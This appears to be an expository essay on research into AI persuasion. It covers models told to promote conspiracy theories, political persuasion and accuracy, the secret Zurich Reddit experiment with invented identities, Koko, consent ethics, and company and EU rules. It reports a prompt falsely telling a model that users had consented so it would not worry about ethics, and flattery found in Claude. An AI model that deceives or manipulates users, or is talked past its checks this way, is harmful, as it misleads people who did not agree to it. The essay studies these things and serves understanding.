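The models had permission to lie, except for the version told to be accurate. A fifth model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories and often argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points even when the model was told to raise it. Newer models may behave differently, but GPT-5.2 shows that a capable model can resist such instructions.

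Telling GPT-4o to be accurate reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds without clearly weakening its arguments against them. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model presented accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Some of the effect remained, because a model can mislead people with true statements by leaving out context. In the first two experiments, when the model argued for the theory, even the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by about 11 points.

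On some measures, the models had more effect when they argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. In the last experiment, people a model had argued out of a theory became much less willing to post in support of it on social media, while those it had argued into one became only slightly more willing, if at all.

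But on average the method moved private beliefs about equally far in either direction, so its benefit depends on who chooses what the chatbot argues. In these experiments the participants chose the theories, and an automated fact-check rated 91% of them false and 2% true. An operator could choose any topic and either side, and users might not notice the difference, since people in the first two experiments considered the model about equally unbiased whichever side it argued.

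### Political persuasion and accuracy

Choosing which beliefs to target is harder in politics, where people can agree on the facts and still disagree about what to do. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed one or more of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average.

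Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by an average of 8.3 points relative to a control group. Telling models to focus on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points. Models told to use moral appeals or deep canvassing, a sympathetic style of listening, were less persuasive than those given the basic instruction. Giving a model personal information about the user added only about half a point.

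Hackenburg and colleagues found that models tended to be more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, but that most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. They used a language model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, after confirming that its ratings broadly matched those of professional fact-checkers. 81% of the claims were accurate, though the figure varied widely.

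| Change to the model | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o in place of the August 2024 version | +3.5 points | −12.5 percentage points |
| Asking for facts and evidence | +2.3 points (average over all models) | −16 points (March 2025 GPT-4o) |
| Generating at least 12 replies and sending the one predicted to persuade best (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
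| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (open models) | No clear change | +4.9 points |

The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's views by 15.9 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average condition.

The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, rather than the reason people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. If that holds more generally, a developer could make a model both persuasive and accurate, but training it only for persuasion would not necessarily make it accurate. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the same time, reports a related experiment on election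 candidates. *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) describes both studies as evidence that chatbots persuade by giving people large amounts of information, some of it invented.

People are poor at noticing false claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who had researched the issues in advance. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of false claims in the conversation. The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points. A model limited to human speed and length did no better than debaters who had practised against an AI, which suggests that the advantage came mostly from how much the models could write.

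The political effects faded much more than the effect on conspiracy beliefs. In the 2025 study, around 40% of the initial effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, an effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 points when researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later. Perhaps people keep hearing arguments from both sides about a current political issue, whereas someone who has given up an old conspiracy theory may rarely hear a new argument for it. The follow-ups also took place after different lengths of time, so conspiracy beliefs might eventually return too.

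### Measured and unmeasured harms

In these experiments, the nearest equivalent of deterioration would be if someone became more convinced of something false. Costello, Pennycook and Rand estimated the effect in subgroups defined by characteristics such as age and trust in AI, and found that belief fell in every subgroup, by 7 to 21 points. This makes it unlikely that the conversations backfired for a large, identifiable group. But as in psychotherapy trials, the average can improve even if some individuals get worse.

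A debunking chatbot could also talk someone out of a true belief. In the 2024 study, 1.2% of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. Their belief rose by 6.5 points relative to the control group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52. The effect on them differed significantly from the effect on people with false beliefs, but there were too few of them to show whether the model avoids weakening true beliefs.

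This risk is greater for recent events. In the Trump and Kirk experiments, participants also rated their agreement that there were "hidden or undisclosed factors" behind the attack. Conversations with the model lowered agreement by nearly 8 points in both cases. But when investigators have not yet established a gunman's motive, undisclosed factors may well exist, so some participants may have moved away from the truth. A model that only encouraged people to wait for evidence would avoid this mistake, but the model in these experiments was instructed to reduce belief.

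The researchers measured trust in AI, and participants may have come to trust it too much. In the first experiment to test both directions, trust rose by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale after the model argued against a theory and by 0.52 after it argued for one, often with false evidence. Across all four experiments combined, the researchers report higher trust after debunking, so it is unclear which kind of conversation raises trust more. Either way, a single conversation with a model that was allowed to lie made people trust AI more. The researchers corrected the false claims immediately, and average belief in the theories then fell below its starting level, but a user deceived outside an experiment would get no correction.

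Trust in a chatbot also seems to depend on things that have little to do with accuracy. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people discussed a controversial topic with GPT-5 and considered it more competent and trustworthy when it shared their opinion. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even if its information was badly wrong. Tools for checking the answers may restore some scepticism.

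People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. A successful debunking might therefore leave someone more open to the next thing a chatbot tells them, or more inclined to ask a chatbot than to check for themselves. Frequent AI users were harder to persuade, which counts somewhat against this worry. To test it properly, researchers would need to follow how people make judgments over many months of use, as well as whether they still hold a particular belief.

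These experiments mainly measured beliefs, trust and intentions, not distress or loneliness. In the 2024 study, people who had discussed their theory became more willing to ignore or argue with others who believed it. The researchers reasonably count this as a benefit, since it may slow the theory's spread. But someone whose partner or closest friends share the belief could damage those relationships by acting on that intention, and a belief questionnaire would record only the improvement in their beliefs.

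### Beliefs that an assistant can't check

Costello and colleagues could count a fall in belief as success because almost all the conspiracy theories in their study were false. An assistant helping someone with a personal problem seldom has such a clear standard. "My colleagues all despise me" is a factual claim, but the assistant can't observe most of the evidence and has only the user's account of it. If it argued against the belief as confidently as GPT-4o explained condensation trails, it would be guessing. It might still change the user's mind, because it can produce plausible alternative explanations faster than the user can assess them.

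The CBT thought test avoids this problem because the user collects the evidence. A colleague's warm answer on Friday wouldn't show what all the colleagues think, but the user would learn something from it that the assistant didn't know.

Some of the things an assistant might try to change, such as habits and values, can't be true or false. Expecting the worst of people is a habit that may be exhausting in a friendly office and useful under a vindictive manager. How much someone should care about their colleagues' approval depends on what they value. A fact-checker could find every sentence in such a conversation accurate and still not know whether the assistant should have changed the person's mind. That depends on whether the person wanted the change, and on how their life goes afterwards compared with the lives of similar people who didn't have the conversation.

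Many real conversations mix these targets. A parent worried about a vaccine may believe a false claim about its side effects, panic at the sight of needles, and think that families, not the state, should make such decisions. The experiments on conspiracy theories support answering the false claim with good evidence. They offer little guidance on how to treat the panic, and they do not justify an assistant arguing against the parent's view of the state.

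## The Reddit persuasion experiment and the requirement of consent

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion by posting AI-written arguments on r/changemyview, a debating forum on Reddit, from accounts that looked like those of ordinary users. Unlike the participants in the conspiracy-theory experiments, the forum's users had not agreed to take part in research and did not know they were talking to an AI. Most of the outcry that followed was about consent, which is harder to obtain than it sounds and protects people less than they might expect.

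### How the experiment worked

r/changemyview has almost four million members. Someone posts an opinion, other people argue against it, and the poster awards a "delta" to any reply that makes them reconsider. The researchers' unsigned draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), explains that they randomly assigned posts to three kinds of AI reply:

- For a generic reply, the models saw only the post.
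- For a personalised reply, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
- For a community-style reply, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o that they had trained on comments that had earned deltas.

The models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and a language model chose between them in a knockout tournament. The winning reply usually appeared on the forum within half an hour. A researcher checked each one for harmful or unethical content.

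Those checks let through many invented life stories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one account that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another that criticised Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and a third that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to classify 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators had released. About 43% claimed an identity for the writer, from an ordinary job to a history of trauma.

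The researchers also gave false information to the model that profiled users. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the instructions, which stated that the users had given informed consent, "so do not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns". Perhaps the researchers expected the model to refuse otherwise. Jaidka and Ahmed write that the agents that argued with users received this instruction, but the published wording concerns only the profiling.

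### The reported persuasion rates

| Replies | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Community-style AI | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The draft describes the AI replies as three to six times as persuasive as human ones, though these figures give a range of 3.3 to 6.7. But the researchers randomised posts only between the three kinds of AI reply, so the comparison with humans is much weaker than the comparison among the AI replies. The human figure covers all direct replies to a post, including careless ones, while each AI reply was chosen as the best of 16 candidates. The draft partly addresses this by also comparing the AI with individual users who had posted at least 30 comments. The personalised replies were more persuasive than 99% of those users.

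The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but excluded those that were later deleted, which left 478. If people who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining posts would make the AI look more persuasive than it was. A delta also records only what someone was willing to concede in public at the time, and the researchers did not follow up to see whether any change of view lasted.

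Profiling people made no detectable difference to how persuasive the replies were. With about 160 posts in each group, personalised replies could have been anywhere from 7 percentage points less successful than generic ones to nearly 10 points more successful. So profiling, the most intrusive part of the experiment, may have gained the researchers nothing. This fits the large British study of political persuasion, where personal information had a very small effect.

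The moderators counted about 1,700 comments, and The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 1,783, both more than the released archive contains. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that the researchers started with 34 accounts, but 21 were soon shadow-banned, meaning that other users could not see their posts. The remaining 13 reportedly averaged 10 to 15 posts a day. This must be their combined total, because even 10 posts a day from each account would have produced more than 15,000 comments in four months.

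The draft also reports that users never suspected the comments came from an AI, and suggests that AI botnets could therefore blend into online communities. However, a Reddit spokesperson told Research Live (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*) that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers disclosed the experiment.

### The complaint and the defence

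The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the moderators said they would have refused permission. They filed an ethics complaint and asked the university to stop the researchers from publishing. The university first replied that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university also gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Reddit then banned the accounts and announced "formal legal demands". The researchers apologised, decided not to publish and stopped using the data.

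According to the draft, the university's ethics committee had approved the study, but the university told 404 Media that the committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the researchers justify it better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. These recommendations were not binding. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* reports that the researchers never sought approval for personalising the arguments. In *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and began the experiment only afterwards.

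The researchers' main defence was that people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them. A propagandist wouldn't ask for consent, so an experiment that did might badly misjudge the danger. The researchers also pointed out that people come to this forum to hear arguments against their views. That is a reasonable defence of posting the arguments, but people who ask to be challenged haven't agreed to hear from false identities, such as a fictional rape survivor.

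The bioethicist Samia Hurst, interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), gives some conditions for conducting a study without participants' consent. It should involve no more risk than daily life, no other method should be able to answer the question, and the knowledge gained should be worth it. Hurst thinks the AI could have humiliated participants or triggered distress, so it is doubtful that the Reddit study met the first condition.

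It probably failed the second as well. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models with elite debaters, participants consented to the study but were not told whether their partner was human. This is incomplete disclosure rather than a lie, a distinction Trott also draws in *Informed consent is central to research ethics*. Researchers can go beyond incomplete disclosure and still get consent. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes experiments in which models argued for conspiracy theories to participants who had agreed to a study whose information might be inaccurate. These methods lose some realism because people know they are in a study. But the Zurich experiment's human comparison was so weak that its extra realism produced little reliable knowledge.

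Jaidka and Ahmed point out that individual consent may not be enough when an experiment affects a whole community. Even users who never talked to one of the experiment's accounts now have more reason to doubt that the person confiding in them is real. The moderators could have spoken for these users, and they told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers who ask first.

### Koko

Koko is a non-profit service on which people give each other emotional support. In January 2023 its co-founder, Rob Morris, announced on Twitter that Koko had used GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, to help about 4,000 people. According to Gizmodo, a person replying to someone in distress could ask the model for a draft, which they could edit, send or reject. The test covered about 30,000 messages.

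In a thread reproduced in New England Psychologist's *Koko Used GPT-3 AI Without Informed Consent from Users*, Morris reported that people rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than those written by humans alone, and that response times halved. With 30,000 messages, even a tiny difference in ratings can be statistically significant, and ratings don't show whether anyone felt better the next day. Morris added that "simulated empathy feels weird, empty," and that the approach stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped write the messages.

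Many readers took this to mean that Koko had hidden the AI from its users. Morris denied it, telling Gizmodo Australia that Koko had explained the feature when people joined and had labelled each message as written with "Koko Bot". His account is hard to reconcile with the original thread, since the label should have told people about the AI immediately. Perhaps many users overlooked it, in which case Koko had disclosed the AI without making sure that they understood.

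According to the AI Incident Database, no ethics board reviewed the test beforehand, Morris considered it exempt from informed consent, and most of Koko's users are adolescents. If Morris's account is right, Koko was far more honest than the Zurich team. A human also decided whether to send each message. But Koko's users had come for help with their mental health, so they had more to lose from a bad reply than people debating teachers' pay on Reddit.

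### What informed consent requires

Informed consent has four elements, and a person can have some without the others.

Capacity is the ability to make the decision in question. Clinicians usually check whether someone can understand the relevant facts, appreciate that those facts apply to them, weigh the options and communicate a choice. A person may have the capacity to choose breakfast but not to refuse an operation. They may also lose or regain capacity within a day.

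Disclosure means telling the person what they need to know to make a reasonable decision. Understanding means that they have taken it in, which a long document doesn't guarantee. Voluntariness means that nobody has pressured or manipulated them into agreeing. If an assistant spends a week making a user feel dependent on it and then asks permission to continue, the user's agreement is barely voluntary.

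Even well-informed people may be unable to resist influence they have agreed to. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, argue that social robots trigger instincts that people can't switch off by remembering that they are dealing with a machine. They think these reactions are stronger for a physical robot than for a character on a screen, so the argument may apply less to chatbots. But it fits the finding that flattering advice influenced people just as much when it was labelled as coming from an AI.

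### What therapists tell their clients

Psychotherapists should explain the aims of the therapy, what the sessions involve, the alternatives (including no treatment), the known risks and the client's right to stop at any time. The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires its members to explain the nature and expected course of therapy as early as feasible. When a treatment has no generally recognised techniques, they must also explain that it is still developing and that taking part is voluntary, and describe the potential risks and alternatives. By analogy, an AI assistant should have to disclose more than a therapist offering standard CBT.

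A careful therapist might tell the person who dreads dinner with their colleagues that the aim is to test the belief that everyone despises them, that the test could confirm it, and that they may feel more anxious in the days before. The therapist could offer to work on coping with hostility instead, and the whole conversation would take no more than a couple of minutes.

A survey of American psychologists that Somberg, Stone and Claiborn published in 1993 found that consent practices varied widely and that therapists tended to cover confidentiality more reliably than risks or alternatives. The survey is old and relies on therapists' own reports. Some of the NHS patients whom Crawford and colleagues surveyed also said they had received too little information before starting therapy.

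Some therapists worry that listing harms will cause them. This happens in medicine, where doctors call it the nocebo effect. In a trial of heart drugs that Myers, Cairns and Singer described in 1987, the consent forms at two of the three centres mentioned possible stomach problems. Six times as many patients dropped out because of minor stomach complaints at those centres as at the third. The researchers had not assigned the forms at random, but the difference is too large to ignore.

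It is less clear whether warnings also weaken talking treatments. A warning may make clients expect to feel worse and give up sooner, but it may also keep those who do feel worse from concluding that therapy has failed. The wording probably matters a good deal. For example, a therapist can disclose the risk and still give a depressed client a reason to continue by truthfully saying that about one person in twenty gets clearly worse during therapy, and that the rate is more than twice as high among similar people without it.

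Few chatbot companies could give an equivalent figure, because the trials rarely report how many people got worse. Most could honestly disclose only that the figure is unknown.

### Hard cases

Suppose a company's terms of service allow it to "personalise and improve the user's experience", and its assistant starts trying to make users more optimistic. The users have clicked "agree", but few will have read the terms, and those who did would not have learned about this plan. The same objection applies to Koko. *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* reports that Morris thought consent unnecessary because users had accepted Koko's standard agreement. When Facebook altered the news feeds of almost 700,000 people to see how it affected the mood of their posts, the researchers wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting its data policy, but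 users could hardly have guessed from that policy that the company might try to make some of them sadder.

Suppose a user who wants help with a spreadsheet types that the idiot who built it should be fired. The assistant fixes the formula, then suggests that anger may be making the work harder and offers a breathing exercise. The user might reasonably find this annoying, but a single remark is visible and easy to ignore, so it hardly needs formal consent. It would be different if the assistant treated the outburst as a symptom and spent the following weeks softening its answers to make the user calmer, because the user agreed only to help with a spreadsheet and doesn't know about the attempt to change their mood. The assistant could ask whether the user wants to talk about the colleague, and accept a refusal.

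A third user asks the assistant to challenge them whenever they assume the worst about people. Two days later it does, and they reply, "That's unfair, you don't know her." The user may be disputing this challenge or withdrawing the request. The assistant should ask which they meant, because it can't do what the user asked if it treats every objection as a withdrawal, and the user can't end the challenges if it treats every objection as resistance to overcome. A clear "stop" should override the earlier request. The user could also say at the start how they want the assistant to handle their objections, but they shouldn't be able to give up the right to stop.

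The hardest case is a person who believes that the neighbours are transmitting thoughts into their head, and who takes any suggestion of seeing a doctor as proof that the assistant is part of the plot. Their condition leads them to refuse help for it, so they may lack the capacity to refuse. In many countries, doctors can treat such a person without consent, but only after an examination and subject to review and appeal. An assistant can't examine anyone and offers no appeal. It has only the user's account, and a few of the users who make strange claims about their neighbours will be right.

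Doubts about a user's capacity therefore don't entitle an assistant to manipulate them for their own good. But the assistant can decline to confirm the delusion without the user's consent, because no user has a right to its agreement. It can acknowledge that the experience is frightening, say that it sees no good evidence of transmissions, and suggest talking to someone they trust. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) warn that a cold reply can hurt people whose distress comes partly from not being believed. They also argue that a system can recognise a risky situation, such as repeated requests to confirm a suspicion, without diagnosing the user or permanently labelling them as vulnerable.

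### Agreeing to become someone different

Some interventions change a person's values, not just a belief about the neighbours. Suppose our diner asks an assistant to help them stop caring what their colleagues think, and six months later they are delighted that they don't care. Their earlier self valued being liked and might have been appalled to see how little they now mind hurting people at work. The later self's approval can't fully justify the intervention, because the intervention produced the standards on which that approval rests. But the earlier self agreed without knowing what it would be like to have the new values, so neither self seems well placed to give informed consent.

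The philosopher L. A. Paul developed the best-known version of this problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned any other way, and some also change what people care about most. Paul imagines someone who could become a vampire. All the vampires say they love it, but they have vampire preferences, so their testimony doesn't show whether the choice is good for a human. Having a first child is a real example. Paul argues that people cannot make such choices rationally just by imagining how each future would feel and picking the one they prefer. They can instead choose based on whether they want to discover what their new life and preferences would be.

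One reply is that consent requires less than Paul suggests. People can consent to their first general anaesthetic without knowing what it is like, as long as they understand the purpose, the main risks and the alternatives. Another reply is that Paul's argument would also undermine consent to university, emigration and marriage, which all change people's values, and nobody thinks consent to them is worthless. That seems right, but people who go to university meet many influences that pull in different directions. An assistant may push users in the same direction every day, towards views that its operator has chosen.

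Concealing the direction makes this much worse. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) used a chatbot instructed to present itself as a neutral ethics coach and to move people's moral ratings up or down, depending on where they started, without telling them which way. Someone who agrees to talk to a neutral coach has agreed to reflect on their values, not to have them shifted in a particular direction.

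Bioethicists have debated the same problem in psychedelic therapy, in which patients take a drug such as psilocybin with a therapist present. In a 2006 study at Johns Hopkins University, about two-thirds of the volunteers later rated their psilocybin session among the five most meaningful experiences of their lives. People often struggle to describe these sessions, which makes it hard to tell a new patient what to expect. In *Ethics and ego dissolution* (2021), William Smith and Dominic Sisti argue for an enhanced form of consent that warns patients about possible changes to their personality and values. Such a warning gives patients who are attached to their present outlook a chance to decline, even if it doesn't convey what the change would be like.

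Staged consent is practical with an assistant because the user can close it at any moment, whereas a patient can't stop a psilocybin session halfway. The drug lasts for hours, so therapists have to settle in advance what they may do during the session. A user can agree to a small change, live with it for a while, and then decide whether to go further. Before starting, the diner might write down that they want to worry less about their colleagues' opinions but still be kind to them.

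Staged consent also has a weakness, because each stage changes the person who is then asked to agree to the next. Someone could approve twenty small changes that add up to one they would never have agreed to at the start. Comparing each step with the original note, rather than with the previous step, would make this drift easier to notice. A friend who knew the user beforehand might also notice it. Neither check should bind the user permanently, because people are entitled to change their minds about what matters. Users can revoke their consent to further change, but this may not restore their old values.

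The problem is much milder for most of what assistants do. Testing a user's belief about Friday's dinner hardly changes the user's values, so ordinary consent is enough.

### Permission and safety

Consent can make an intervention permissible without making it safe. Patients in the suicide-prevention trial were free to refuse the online skills training, but offering it still seems to have done harm.

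Users also cannot consent on behalf of other people. If an assistant wrongly persuades someone that their partner is controlling, the partner suffers much of the harm without having consented to the persuasion.

The Zurich researchers wronged people by deceiving them, even if most of the conversations were harmless. Nobody knows whether anyone became more distressed, because the team counted deltas and Reddit's reputation points and did not ask participants how they felt.

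## Rules on when an assistant may try to influence its users

OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules allow an assistant to give users a reason to reconsider their views, but not to manipulate them or make their decisions for them. The law has more gaps. It bans some seriously harmful manipulation and restricts products that claim to provide therapy, but a general-purpose assistant can often legally do much the same things as those products if this isn't described as therapy.

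### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) gives the company's definitions. Faithfulness, which OpenAI calls the foundation, means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care covers everyone the model's work affects, so it includes a message's recipient as well as the person who asked for it.

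A model that looks beyond its literal instructions might act on its own guess about what the user really wants. In a passage on this risk, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI says the model should consider how a user might respond after learning more or thinking for longer, and raise those considerations where appropriate. But the model shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. OpenAI gives the example of someone who might regret sending an angry email.

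The Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes another example, in which a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. OpenAI counts it as a violation to go straight ahead, because that ignores the earlier request, or to refuse flatly, because that takes the earlier request too far. The model should ask whether the user is making a deliberate exception or would like to wait before deciding. OpenAI also tells the model not to turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture, and to encourage users' ties with other people where this fits their goals.

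Each rule has a level of authority that determines who can change it. Nobody can override a root rule during a conversation, and only OpenAI can change a system rule. Developers can change the rules at the next level, and users can change the rules at the level below that by asking explicitly. The assistant sets aside guidelines, the lowest level, whenever the context makes clear that the user wants something else. OpenAI puts as many rules as it can at this level to avoid being paternalistic.

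OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version, also contains red lines, including a commitment not to let its models be used to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 version leaves the red lines unchanged. In the 2025 version, OpenAI promises to be transparent with ChatGPT users about the important rules behind its models' behaviour, but it only encourages businesses that build on those models to do the same. Those businesses' customers may therefore never learn an assistant's instructions.

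### Anthropic's constitution

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules because judgment can adapt to new situations, though it accepts that this makes a model less predictable and harder to evaluate. It reserves absolute prohibitions for a few especially dangerous kinds of behaviour.

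In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives while giving weight to their long-term flourishing. It tries to reconcile the two by describing what a good presence in someone's life is like. It regards flattery, fostering isolation and enabling unhealthy patterns as corrosive, but it also considers moralising and paternalism disrespectful. Relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it. Claude can also give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other support.

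In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Mowshowitz lists "non-manipulative" among the kinds of honesty that Anthropic asks for. Claude may change people's beliefs by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion. It must not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. Operators can restrict what Claude does, but they can't instruct it to manipulate users against their own interests.

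### One angry message

Suppose a user asks for help wording an angry message that accuses a colleague of deliberately leaving them off a meeting invitation. The assistant's memory contains three similar requests from the past two months. In two of them, the user later mentioned that the slight had been a mistake. This time, the user has asked only for help with wording.

The verdicts below are inferences from general rules, although the second response closely matches OpenAI's own example.

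| What the assistant does | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the message as asked | Permitted, unless it is abusive enough to harm the colleague | Same |
| Writes it and asks whether the omission could have been an accident | Permitted where appropriate, but not required | Same |
| Mentions the two earlier mistakes | Permitted if relevant and proportionate | Left to Claude's judgment |
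| Writes a gentler message and presents it as what the user wanted | Ruled out | Ruled out as dishonest |
| Refuses to help until the user has examined the belief | Ruled out as overriding the user's choice | Ruled out as paternalistic |
| Spends the next few weeks trying to make the user less suspicious, without telling them | Ruled out | Ruled out |

The third response is the hardest to judge. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI now tells the model to distinguish what a user has said from what the model has inferred. "You told me last month that the missing invitation was a mistake" repeats the user's own statement, while "You tend to assume the worst" is an inference from a few conversations. Those conversations are a poor sample because people are less likely to ask for help with a message when they give a colleague the benefit of the doubt. The user may be suspicious only of this colleague, and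 may be right.

Both companies leave out important details, such as how many angry messages would justify mentioning a pattern and how soon the assistant may bring it up again after the user dismisses it. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email example fits his complaint, since most people can imagine regretting one. A more useful example would show what OpenAI wants the assistant to do when a user has sent four such emails, regrets none of them and is losing friends.

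The operator can also affect whether an assistant may try to influence a user. If a company used either model in a coaching app that openly promises to challenge users' assumptions, pointing out the pattern would be part of the service. But the company couldn't tell the model to exploit the user's fear of rejection to sell a longer subscription.

Google DeepMind's main rule on harmful manipulation is a threshold it added to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets out how the company will respond when a model becomes capable of severe harm. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. Such a model needs stronger safeguards. The rule could matter for an election or a financial panic, but it gives no guidance on one angry message.

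Banning manipulative techniques may not prevent manipulation's effects. In nine experiments for Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how often it succeeded in influencing people. A developer could therefore remove most of the banned techniques and still have a model that influences people too easily.

All these rules describe how assistants are meant to behave. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude. Both companies disapprove of flattery, yet Anthropic, using its own classifier, found it in a quarter of Claude's conversations about relationships.

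### Break reminders and referrals to people

Some product features are meant to change users' habits. In August 2025 OpenAI added reminders to ChatGPT that suggest a break during long sessions. Character.AI notifies people after an hour on its platform, and in November 2025 it barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. Users didn't ask for these features, but they can see and dismiss the reminders.

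The companies have published little on whether the reminders help. The closest evidence comes from gambling. Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths (2014) studied a website that began showing a pop-up message to people who had played 1,000 slot-machine games in a row. About nine times as many sessions ended at that point as before, but these were still fewer than 1% of the sessions that reached it. Most people who are absorbed in something apparently close the message and carry on.

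Another common reminder, that the user is talking to a machine, might even hurt some people. The public health researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in 2026 that it could deepen isolated users' distress by reminding them that their confidant isn't human. A company with millions of users could test this hypothesis quite cheaply by varying the reminders at random.

Companies also direct distressed users to human help. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts to update ChatGPT's default model, and that 65% to 80% fewer responses fell short of its standards after the update. This is a large improvement in the model's responses, but it doesn't show how many users contacted a helpline or a friend, or whether they felt better afterwards.

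The wording of a referral can affect whether people seek help. In a randomised trial on Koko, a peer-support service, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) compared an ordinary list of crisis services with a version that asked people what might stop them from using one and responded to their concerns. People who saw the second version were 23% more likely to report using a crisis service. Someone who fears that a helpline will send the police to their home may not call, even if an assistant keeps repeating the number.

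Teenagers get more of this steering. Under OpenAI's principles for users under 18, the model should encourage offline relationships and trusted resources, and put safety first even when this conflicts with other goals. If the person writing the angry message were 15, the assistant would have more reason to suggest talking to a parent or teacher.

These rules may conflict with a company's commercial interests, since a user who takes a break might not come back that day. OpenAI says it aims to optimise for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on its products that doesn't benefit them. Outsiders could check that claim much more easily if the company published how usage and well-being changed when it introduced break reminders.

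### Manipulation under the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulative AI systems outright. Four conditions must hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
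- As a result, someone makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic circumstances. It has a similar harm threshold. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

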